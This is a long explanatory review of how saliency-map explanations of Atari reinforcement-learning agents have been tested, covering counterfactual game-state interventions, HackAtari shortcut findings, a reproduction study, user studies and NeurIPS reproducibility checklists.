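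The 7% figure is best read as describing the literature up to 2019. A few searches turned up no later survey of the same kind, and Beylier and Selder still cited the figure in 2025. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 0.7% of explainable AI papers report an evaluation with people. That figure counts papers rather than claims, and people can find an explanation helpful even when it is false.

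### Changing the picture or changing the game

To test a claim, an experimenter has to change only what the claim is about. The changes used to produce saliency maps mostly don't do this. For example, blurring a patch of bricks alters the pixels but leaves every brick in place in the game's internal state, producing an image the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion.

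They prefer to alter the game state, the game's internal record of where everything is, and have the game draw the new screen. Moving the whole wall sideways keeps the gap in it, so the concept of a tunnel survives. They call such a change semantics-preserving. A "fat-hand" intervention changes the concept under study, as when moving the player alters several relevant things at once. Which kind a change is depends on the claim. Moving only the wall, for example, preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle.

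The standard Atari emulator makes it difficult to edit a game's state because it provides the screen and 1,024 bits of memory without labels for what the bits mean. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch for *ToyBox*. An experimenter can pause these versions at any point, export the state as readable data, edit it and let the agent play on.

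Toybox's copies of the games cannot be exact because the source code of the originals is not public. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) checked the copies by training ten agents with each of three algorithms and comparing the results with those from the original games. The scores were similar and the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order, except in Space Invaders, where the scores are not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

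With the state under control, Atrey and colleagues could derive a prediction from a claim. The network's weights do not change during the test. If the network has learned to recognise tunnels, then moving a tunnel should leave it about as salient as before:

s(T(x)) ≈ s(x)

Here s(x) is the average saliency in a box around object x, and T is a change that preserves the concept. The prediction assumes that the agent learned a general concept that applies to a tunnel anywhere on the screen. When the prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong.

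### The tunnel in Breakout

In the first case study, the Breakout test, the saliency did not follow the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its closeness to the tunnel might have caused the difference. However, the saliency still did not follow the tunnel when they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, or when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which keeps the distances between them the same. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen.

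As evidence, the paper shows maps of what appears to be a single frame and reports no statistical test. This evidence does not cover the second half of the claim, that the agent is "maneuvering the paddle to hit the ball toward that region", because the case study did not measure where the ball went.

Foley and colleagues had measured this a year earlier, without saliency maps. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel with one brick still to clear. An agent that seeks out tunnels should hit that brick quickly wherever the column is. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and repeated each test 30 times.

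Foley and colleagues tested two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million, and rejected the tunnel claim for both. Median times ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The first agent tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and the second to the centre column, regardless of where the unfinished tunnel was. Tosch and colleagues report the same result for an agent with the same 50-million-step training, which may be the agent Foley and colleagues tested.

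Weak play does not explain the result. The 50-million-step agent averaged 777 points out of 864, so it could nearly finish the game without aiming at tunnels in general. In another test, the ball started at angles that both agents had probably never met in training, and they still returned it from almost every direction. This is evidence that they had learned to track the ball.

The two studies cover different parts of the tunnel claim. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in an agent trained with A2C, while Foley and colleagues measured the behaviour of PPO agents. In both studies, the strategy people had thought was general was tied to a place on the screen.

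### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a maze of passages and avoids enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They proposed that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in the game, which would let it follow similar paths each time. They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
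- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 points at every step

They recorded the reward and the saliency of the score display over the first 1,000 steps, averaging each over 50 samples. The changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the display's saliency stayed close to normal. They concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, because the display was similarly salient whether the agent played well or badly.

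The experiment also partly supports the map, which marked the score as important, because tampering with the score harmed the agent's play. Neither the map nor the experiment shows how the agent used the score. An agent that uses the score to look up its next move and one that merely relies on the score rising could both play worse when the score is wrong.

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether saliency and reward changed together. For each intervention, they correlated the difference in reward from the original game with the difference in saliency. According to the paper's text, the correlations for object saliency were insignificant for all but one intervention, but the table in the appendix shows the opposite.

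| Change to the score | Object saliency: r | p | Perturbation saliency: r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated resets | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | 0.000007 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | 0.00015 | −0.09 | 0.007 |

For object saliency, three of the four p-values are far below 0.05. The error must be in the text, because the table is consistent with itself. The usual test of a correlation computes

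t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.274 and n = 1,000 steps, t is about 9.0, which gives the very small p-value in the table. The other three rows also fit n = 1,000.

These p-values nevertheless exaggerate the evidence. The test assumes 1,000 independent observations, but the reward is nearly the same from one step to the next. If the 1,000 steps held only as much information as 50 independent ones, a correlation of 0.274 would give a p-value of about 0.05. Early deaths may also have created some of the correlation. After a death, Atrey and colleagues froze the reward and set the saliency to zero, which lowers both differences together.

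The size of the correlations is more informative than the p-values. The correlations reach 0.274, so changes in saliency account for at most about 8% of the variation in changes in reward (0.274² ≈ 0.075). Correlations for Jacobian maps are similar, at up to 0.286. The conclusion that saliency is a poor guide to how well the agent plays therefore still holds despite the mistake, but the relationship is weak rather than absent.

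### Distance to enemies in Amidar

On the saliency maps, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, which would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of one episode and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlations should be negative.

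| Enemy | Object, observed | Perturbation, observed | Jacobian, observed | Object, after moving | Perturbation, after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.204 | −0.055 | −0.001 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | −0.191 | −0.145 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.283 | −0.113 | −0.022 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.320 | −0.087 | −0.028 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.217 | −0.076 | −0.063 | 0.032 |

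The paper states that there is clearly no correlation in the observed frames. This is roughly right for object saliency, where only enemy 4 shows a clear relationship in the expected direction. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 looks like a misprint, since its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298 instead.

For perturbation saliency, however, the correlation is negative for all five enemies, and every p-value is below 10⁻⁸. Jacobian saliency shows a weaker pattern in the same direction. Successive frames are not independent here either, so the true p-values are larger. Still, the five negative correlations agree with the observers' impression that nearby enemies were brighter, and that impression was probably correct, at least for perturbation maps.

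Moving the enemies is the better test of cause and effect, and most of the correlations from this test are close to zero. The exception is enemy 1 under perturbation saliency (p = 0.01), but this is weak evidence because it is the best of five results. Some of the tests were also small. The correlation and p-value reported for enemy 2 imply only about 110 measurements. With so few, a true correlation of 0.19, as seen for that enemy in the observed frames, would reach significance only about half the time. The intervention therefore rules out a strong effect of distance but could have missed a weak one.

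The Jacobian results after moving the enemies are all listed as zero, including the p-values. A p-value of zero would normally mean very strong evidence of an effect, but the moved enemies may have had no measurable Jacobian saliency, leaving nothing to correlate.

Distance might not matter in this game because the enemies move predictably. Tosch and colleagues observed that enemies in the original Amidar follow fixed loops, so the standard Toybox version stores their routes in a table. If an experimenter moves an enemy, the enemy returns to the next position on its route. An agent can therefore survive by learning where the enemies will be at each moment, without looking at how close they are.

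To test whether agents do this, Tosch and colleagues took an agent trained against enemies that followed fixed routes, then changed how the enemies moved. In some tests the enemies turned at random, and in others they chased the player on sight. They also started the enemies near the player. The agent coped surprisingly well at first, but it was using the jump button to pass over the enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one it had trained on. They concluded that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

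If the agent in the case study had learned the same thing, a saliency map in which distance had no effect would be accurate. The explanation would still be wrong, but the mistake would be people's assumption that an agent must watch for nearby enemies to avoid them.

### Modified games and falling scores

Atrey and colleagues trained agents for the three case studies and chose the hypotheses by watching those agents play. The results therefore do not refute the survey's 43 untested claims, which concern other teams' agents. Testing those claims in Toybox would require running the original checkpoints on slightly different graphics, which could themselves cause a poor result.

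HackAtari avoids this problem by modifying the original games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) identified which memory cells control particular features of a game and overwrote them during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The collection has more than 224 variations, and they evaluated 32 of them across 17 games.

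Most of the agents came from public repositories, and all had trained only on the unmodified games. Each score summarises 30 episodes over three seeds. One passage in the paper describes these seeds as three separately trained agents, but others describe them as evaluation seeds. Only separately trained agents would show whether a result survives retraining.

These are some of the average scores, with the original game first and the modified game second.

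| Modification | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
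| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

The DQN agents scored lower in 27 of the 32 variations. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and compute the relative change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and modified games, and R and R′ are the corresponding scores for random play. If random play scored −21 in both versions of Pong, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 would give (6 − 39)/39, a loss of 85%.

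Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, meaning cues that worked in training but are incidental to the game. To show that the modified games were not just harder, they had people play 15 of them. People scored higher on the modified version of 13 games, slightly lower on Bank Heist and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Every participant played the modified game last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

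The Pong result is good evidence of a shortcut. DQN and PPO go from winning easily to losing heavily when only the opponent's behavior changes and the ball and the agent's own paddle look and move as before. In normal play the opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows the ball's height. Earlier work cited by Blüml and colleagues found that saliency maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles. These maps are compatible with the true explanation, that the agent mainly uses the opponent, but a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent watches the ball.

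Other falls in score are harder to interpret. Recolouring the ball and paddle in Breakout reduces PPO's score from 391 to 4, but this does not show whether the agent was tracking the right object, because even an agent that tracked the ball perfectly would fail if it could no longer recognise it. Making all the bricks red did not lower PPO's score, which matches Beylier and Selder's recolouring test. It did not lower DQN's score either, whereas their recolouring did. The recoloured bricks in the two tests may have differed in brightness, which is the only difference between colours that remains once the image is converted to grey.

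In Seaquest, removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them. An agent that had earned most of its score that way would lose those points even if it played sensibly. The human players were not experts and probably had fewer such points to lose. The collapse in the agents' scores shows that they did not find another way to earn points, which is a limitation of the agents, but it doesn't identify the cue they had been using.

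The agents also reacted differently. IMPALA, which has a more complex network, lost little performance in Pong or Freeway. Blüml and colleagues infer that the architecture matters more than the learning algorithm. But they describe PPO's network as the standard small one in the main text and as IMPALA-style in the appendix. If the appendix is right, PPO's large losses are evidence against their inference.

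### What a behavioural test can establish

HackAtari's evaluation reports scores but not saliency, so apart from the Pong example it provides no evidence about any particular saliency map. Atrey and colleagues' tunnel test reports saliency but not behaviour. Measuring both in the same agent could distinguish explanations that neither measurement can distinguish alone. When an experimenter moves the tunnel, such a test has four possible outcomes.

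| | The agent sends the ball to the moved tunnel | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| The moved tunnel is bright | Supports the claim that the agent aims at tunnels | The tunnel affects the output, but the agent does not aim at it |
| The moved tunnel is dark | The map misses something the agent uses | The agent's habit is tied to a location, and the map may be accurate |

The published evidence on tunnels points towards the bottom right cell, where the explanation fails even though the saliency method works correctly, but this reading requires combining saliency from one agent with behaviour from others. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour is therefore a sound warning about interpretation. It does not prove that the maps misidentify which pixels matter, which is a question for fidelity tests.

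A single success proves little, because an agent can pass a test for the wrong reason. Foley and colleagues' agent that always aimed at the centre would pass any test that put the tunnel there. They discovered this only because they tried the tunnel in every column. Thirty trials with the tunnel in the centre would have given the same wrong answer each time, so the number and variety of changes matter as much as the number of trials.

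It also helps to measure the behaviour that a claim predicts, as well as the score. For Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues suggested that their agent monitored the area above its ship, perhaps to check whether it was protected from enemy fire. Tosch and colleagues removed some or all of the shields and recorded where their own agent spent its time. The agent kept to the same places, so it was apparently not seeking shelter. The score alone would have been weak evidence, because even random moves score fairly well in Toybox's version of the game.

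That result comes from only one agent. In HackAtari, moving the shields by three pixels reduced DQN's score by almost nine-tenths and PPO's by less than a fifth. Some agents evidently depend on exactly where the shields are, but the drop in score does not show whether DQN had been hiding behind them, aiming past them or using them as landmarks.

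## What happened when a second team checked an explanation study?

No one appears to have formally reproduced the saliency results of Greydanus and colleagues or Puri and colleagues, including in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a recurring event in which volunteers try to repeat published papers. Other teams have reused the two groups' methods and agents, but to compare methods, not to check the original explanations. For example, Huber, Limmer and André re-implemented the blurring method for new DQN agents.

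The closest formal check by a second team examined a method that does not produce saliency maps. Four students tested four claims about the method. Three held in the one environment for which they had the original code, and only one of those three held in any other environment. Three user studies also tested whether saliency maps help people understand an agent, each using different agents and maps. The smallest reported a large improvement, and the largest found mostly no significant difference.

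### A re-implementation without results

The challenge's 2019 edition, the NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge, had separate tracks for re-implementing a paper's baselines, running further experiments with its released code, and replicating its main results from scratch. For this event, Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, re-implemented the agent of Mott and colleagues, whose built-in attention doubles as a saliency map. In his version, the policy's memory produces several queries at each step. The network compares each query q with a vector kᵢ for every screen location i, and gives that location the weight

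Aᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)

Each query has its own map, with weights that sum to 1. Lovering published the code but apparently no scores or maps, so it is unknown whether his agents played as well as the originals or attended to the same things. Comparing the maps would also have required a rule for matching queries between agents, because training does not fix their order. The query that follows the player in one agent could correspond to any query in another, or to none.

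### Reproducing a method based on training data

*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, is a formal attempt by four students at the University of Amsterdam to reproduce a 2023 paper by Deshmukh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SARFA. The 2023 paper's method attributes an agent's decision to trajectories, which are recorded sequences of play in the agent's training data, rather than to parts of the screen.

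The method applies to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It works as follows:

1. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar trajectories into clusters.
2. For each cluster, the experimenter trains a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
3. The experimenter checks which of the new policies choose a different action in the state to be explained.
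4. The method attributes the decision to one cluster. It tends to pick clusters whose removal changes the action but alters the data as a whole relatively little.

Deshmukh and colleagues had not published their code, but they sent the students the code for Grid-World, a small maze, and for some of its experiments. The students had to write the programs for Seaquest and HalfCheetah themselves, including the attribution procedure. The students also added Breakout and Q\*bert. They could download recordings of play for all four of these environments, and pretrained networks for converting the trajectories.

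| Claim | Grid-World | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a cluster lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Held | Held | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Clusters share a recognisable behaviour | Held | One of three behaviours found | None found | None found | None found |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Held | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
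| People can identify the responsible trajectories | Similar result, but too little evidence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

On the first claim, the Grid-World policies trained without one cluster had an average estimated value of 0.3029, close to the original paper's 0.3027. The policy trained on all the data had a value of 0.307. In Seaquest, the numbers differed from the original paper's, but every policy trained without one cluster still had a lower value than the policy trained on all the data. In HalfCheetah, seven of the ten policies trained without one cluster had a higher value than the policy trained on all the data.

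The support from Breakout is weak. All five policies trained without one cluster had lower values than the policy trained on all the data, but one was lower by only 0.001, and the students don't report how much the values vary between seeds. Even if leaving out data made no difference, the policy trained on all the data would have the highest value of the six by chance one time in six.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Deshmukh and colleagues trained their agents "until saturation" without defining the term. The students trained theirs for ten rounds of 100 steps, which took up to eight hours on a laptop. They also switched from Seaquest v4 to v5, which changed the available actions and, according to the current documentation, turns on sticky actions. Actions in HalfCheetah are continuous, so the students had to decide how close two actions must be to count as the same. The claim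 may be false in HalfCheetah, or the agents may have learned too little to test it.

To test the second claim, the students looked for clusters in which more than 90% of the trajectories showed a given behaviour. In Grid-World, they found all three behaviours from the original paper, such as falling into lava. In Seaquest, they clearly linked only one cluster to a behaviour, refilling oxygen. They also link two clusters to the submarine's destruction in their appendix, but do not count this as a success in their discussion.

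The third claim rested on a few plotted examples, which the students could regenerate with the original code. This sometimes took several attempts because the code did not fix the random seed, so the clusters varied. The students then measured the distance between each state and the trajectories to which the decision there was attributed. In a larger maze of 11 by 11 cells, the average distance was mostly above six steps.

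However, this measure favours the claim because it averages the distance over all of a trajectory's cells, unless the trajectory passes through the state. For example, a straight path of ten cells that starts right next to the state has an average distance of 5.5. The students don't report the distance for randomly chosen trajectories, so we can't tell whether the responsible ones were unusually far away.

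The human study had 20 participants, twice as many as the original. For each of two states, they saw four trajectories, two of them from the responsible cluster, and chose the one that best explained the agent's action. They answered correctly 29 times out of 40 (72.5%). Random guessing would average 50%, and 40 independent guesses would score this high only about 0.3% of the time. The students still concluded that their sample was too small to support the claim. Their caution is reasonable because each person answered twice and both states came from one small maze.

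Overall, the original findings held up best in Grid-World. It was the only environment with original code, but it was also the simplest, so this one reproduction does not show how much the missing code mattered.

### Three studies of people using saliency maps

The participants in Grid-World had to judge which explanation was right. User studies of saliency maps usually ask instead whether people understand an agent better with the maps than without them. Greydanus and colleagues ran a small study of this type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) and *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) report larger ones. Dodge and Fern worked on both the Greydanus and Anderson studies.

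| | Greydanus and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Huber, Weitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 students | 124 people without AI training | 133 online workers |
| Agents | Two Breakout agents, one trained to rely on hint pixels | One agent in a purpose-built strategy game | Three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards |
| Saliency method | Blurring | Changing the properties of objects | Relevance propagation |
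| Comparison | Same people before and after seeing maps | Separate groups with maps, reward bars, both or neither | Separate groups with two kinds of video, each with or without maps |
| Tasks | Pick the agent with the more robust strategy; name what each agent uses | Predict 14 moves; describe how the agent decides | Pick the better player; name key objects; describe strategies |
| Effect of maps | Correct picks rose from 35.5% to 58.1%; no significance test | Better descriptions (p = 0.086); no consistent gain in prediction | No significant benefit in nine tests |

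The percentages in Greydanus and colleagues' study mean that 11 of the 31 students picked the right agent before seeing the maps and 18 did afterwards. Whether the increase is statistically significant depends on how many students changed their minds in each direction, which the paper does not report. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away, a sign test would give p = 0.016. If ten switched to the right answer and three switched away, it would give p = 0.09.

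All the students saw the maps second, so some may have changed their answers just because they had watched the agents twice. After seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students named the hint pixels, so the maps did show what the overfit agent was using. This was an unusually easy case, though, because the experimenters had planted the flaw in one visible place.

Anderson and colleagues compared maps with reward bars, which split an action's value into parts:

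Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c is one of six types of reward, such as the reward for damaging an enemy fort. People who saw both saliency maps and bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars may account for much of this difference. Comparing everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not gives p = 0.012, while the same comparison for maps gives p = 0.086.

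The effect on predictions varied from one decision to the next, and extra information sometimes made the task harder. In one case, everyone who had only bars guessed wrong, apparently because they did not realise how much the agent's own health mattered. In three others, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

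Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed people short video summaries of each agent, made from either random moments or moments selected by an algorithm. The algorithm picks varied states in which the agent's choice matters most, judged by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values. Without saliency maps, people who saw the selected summaries picked the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, against 1.63 with random summaries (p = 0.014). Adding maps raised the score for random summaries to about 1.95 (p = 0.062) but made little difference for selected ones (p = 0.307).

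Maps may even have lowered scores on another task, in which people named the objects that mattered most to each agent. With random clips, the average score was 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them. The reported p-value of 0.965 obscures this because it comes from a one-sided test for whether maps helped. A test for whether they hurt would give about 0.035. Nobody had predicted that result, and it is one of many possible comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

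Many participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the object task mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent with widely spread attention must be good because it considered more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. Practice may help people read the maps. In an earlier study by Iyer and colleagues, people judged whether saliency maps matched clips of Pac-Man, and their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

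### Why the results differ

The results of the two larger studies are closer than their conclusions. Both teams scored written descriptions of how an agent behaves. Assuming roughly normal scores and equal groups, Anderson and colleagues' result implies that a random person who saw maps would outscore one who did not about 59% of the time. Among people who saw selected clips, Huber, Weitz and colleagues' result (p = 0.088) implies about 60%. With about 30 people per group, an effect of this size would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Maps may therefore help modestly with this task, but neither study was large enough to confirm it.

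The other results are harder to reconcile because the agents, maps, tasks and measures all differ. Greydanus and colleagues' maps may have seemed more useful because one agent had an obvious flaw, because blurring produced better maps, or because spotting a flaw is easier than judging which agent plays better. Their before-and-after design could also have inflated the effect, and the published numbers are consistent with any of these explanations.

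The maps themselves could also explain the weak results in Ms. Pac-Man. Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran sanity checks on their method and found that its maps did not depend enough on the network's last layers. Such maps may show what the network detects on the screen without showing why it prefers one action. Better maps might have helped people more, but some participants also found it hard to follow moving overlays on video.

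To separate these causes, a team would have to change one thing at a time. For example, it could keep the Ms. Pac-Man agents, clips and questions, and replace only the relevance maps with maps made by blurring. Any difference in people's answers would then come from the maps. The team would need the agents' weights and the exact frames, since the new maps have to explain the same network on the same input. Huber, Weitz and colleagues put their code and videos online and offer the recorded play on request. Even the videos without maps would not be enough, because each image merges two successive frames and part of the screen is blacked out to hide the score.

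The reverse experiment, using relevance maps on the Breakout agents, would require adapting the method to a network with memory. Anderson and colleagues released their game, study materials and code, but their maps are difficult to transfer to Atari. Their method can change one property at a time because their agent receives separate layers for properties such as health and whether an object is a friend or an enemy, which an Atari screen doesn't have.

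A direct comparison would also need the same questions and scoring rules, and each participant's answers. For instance, anyone with the individual answers from the Breakout study could count how many students switched in each direction and run the missing significance test.

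## What has to be released so that others can examine the same agent?

To recompute a published saliency map, a second team needs the agent's weights and the exact inputs shown in the figure. To test whether the explanation holds for other agents, it also needs the means to train more of them. NeurIPS accepts either a checkpoint or detailed instructions for reproducibility, so researchers can follow the conference's rules and still leave out what others need for one of these tasks. File size is rarely an obstacle to sharing Atari agents, because the weights and displayed inputs usually total well under 100 MB.

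### From the 2019 checklist to the current one

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. Authors had to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again for the final version. They stated whether the paper gave the hyperparameters and the method for choosing them, the number of evaluation runs, error bars, and links to the code and the dataset or simulation environment. No question covered the trained network or the number of training runs.

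A separate policy encouraged but did not require authors to release code. It applied only to papers with experiments on a new or modified algorithm, so it could exclude a study that used a known saliency method on a standard agent. Authors could also submit a reimplementation instead of the code that had produced their results. A reimplementation is enough for others to use the algorithm but not to rerun a figure.

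The guidance began to include trained models in 2020. Meta AI's *new code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced a checklist for code repositories as part of that year's NeurIPS submission process. According to DevClass, a software news site, the checklist includes pretrained models. Another version of Pineau's checklist, on a McGill University page, also includes them under shared code.

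*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) includes a completed copy of a recent NeurIPS checklist. One question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main experimental results, as far as this affects its main claims. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors can do this with detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, a checkpoint or some other suitable means.

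The next question is about open access to data and code. Authors may answer "no" unless code is central to the contribution, as in a new benchmark. Under the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), papers without a checklist face rejection before review, but NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject. Rodriguez and Rohrbach answered "no" and promised to release their code later. Their study used another team's public checkpoints for three of the methods they compared.

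### Did checklists change what authors share?

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Pineau and colleagues did not treat this rise as proof that the conference's reproducibility programme had improved the papers. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers to its checklist useful. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging authors to submit code.

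*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven items, such as a link to code. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. To test whether checklists had contributed, the paper compared the yearly growth of each item before and after each conference introduced its checklist or, in one case, an optional reproducibility statement. Growth was faster afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons (p = 0.84). At NeurIPS, code sharing grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it.

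This test could easily miss a modest effect, because growth has to slow as an item approaches 100% and the later trend for ICML rests on only two years. Hardware descriptions were the exception, with faster growth at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, it rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Checklists may therefore work best for details that authors can add in a sentence.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language research and found that authors reported more hyperparameters and summary statistics after a checklist was introduced in 2020. Some of that increase could be part of an existing trend. Neither this study nor Coakley and colleagues' measured how often authors release the trained network. It was not among Coakley and colleagues' seven items, and Magnusson and colleagues' main findings concern other information.

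Authors' checklist answers can also be wrong. About 40% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 reported providing code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Rodriguez and Rohrbach answered "yes" to the question on error bars and statistical significance but acknowledged having no separate confidence intervals or significance tests. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution".

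### What a truthful answer can leave out

Suppose a team trains ten agents, reports their average score with error bars, and draws saliency maps for one of them on six frames. The team can truthfully answer "yes" to the questions about its main result, but readers still do not know which agent the maps show, why the team picked it, or how the six frames were chosen.

Choosing the agent with the best training return can yield a poor example of what the training method can achieve. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and selected the one with the highest average return during training. In tests of all eight from the same 100 starting positions, the selected agent averaged 163.65 points, while four of the others reached the maximum of 500.

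Other checklists come closer to covering this choice. REFORMS, a checklist hosted by Princeton University for research that uses machine learning, includes how the paper's models were selected. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a language-research conference, includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs. NeurIPS asks only whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. The answer would not show how many agents a team trained or how it chose among them.

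The displayed inputs may also be incomplete, even if a paper prints every frame for which it shows a map. Greydanus and colleagues' agents had an LSTM memory layer, so their outputs depended on both the current frame and earlier ones. To recompute one of their maps, a second team would need either all the frames since the start of the episode or the contents of the memory at that moment, which are 512 numbers for a layer of 256 units.

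### What a description, code and a checkpoint permit

A checkpoint and training instructions can each satisfy the NeurIPS question, but they are useful for different tasks.

| | Written description | Training code | Checkpoint with code to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | No | Only if training repeats exactly | Yes, with the original inputs and saliency code |
| Retrain | Yes, if complete | Yes | No |
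| Retest | On a new agent | On a new agent | On the original agent |
| Cost to the authors | Space in the paper | Time to tidy and document the code | Storage, usually a few megabytes for Atari |
| Cost to the second team | Programming and training | Training | Little computation |
| Ageing | Stays readable, but gaps become harder to fill | Stops running as libraries change | Weights survive, but the code that loads them may not |

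A team working from a written description has to write its own program, which can expose mistakes it would have copied with the original code. But descriptions often omit details. Pineau and colleagues cite a study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, but the difference also suggests that authors knew things their papers left out. Those details become harder to obtain as authors move to other work.

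Sharing code seems to make results easier to reproduce, though the direct evidence is thin. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. These samples are small, and a two-sided Fisher test of the difference gives p = 0.06.

Even with the same code and settings, training can go differently on another machine. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) shows learning curves from one program, moolib, that varied markedly between hardware configurations despite identical hyperparameters. Other researchers therefore can't rely on training code to recover the agent in a figure.

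### Shared collections

Some researchers have released agents or training records for general use. In 2018, a team mostly from Uber AI Labs released the Atari Model Zoo, a collection of agents trained with several algorithms on many Atari games, with code for loading and visualising them. Different teams can use such a collection to compare saliency methods on the same agents without training any themselves, but they cannot use it to check a claim about an agent outside it.

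Open RL Benchmark is more useful for retraining. It holds records of about 25,000 training runs, totaling 72,000 hours of tracking. Each record includes the hyperparameters, library versions and exact command, including the seed. For runs from the CleanRL library, a tool prints the commands needed to repeat them. In Huang and colleagues' example, the commands install the recorded library versions, download the training program and start a PPO agent on BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 with seed 3. The v4 in the game's name means that sticky actions were off.

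The tracked data also include returns, losses and changes in settings throughout training. A team whose new agent scores poorly can compare its learning curve with the original agent's to see when the two diverged.

Liu's experiment was much smaller, but he released a much fuller record of it. His archive of 584 files (4.7 GB) contains checkpoints, logs of the weight updates, and traces of the states, actions and rewards. The archive comes with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, so that users can confirm they have an exact copy. A separate package links each main number in the paper to the file that produced it.

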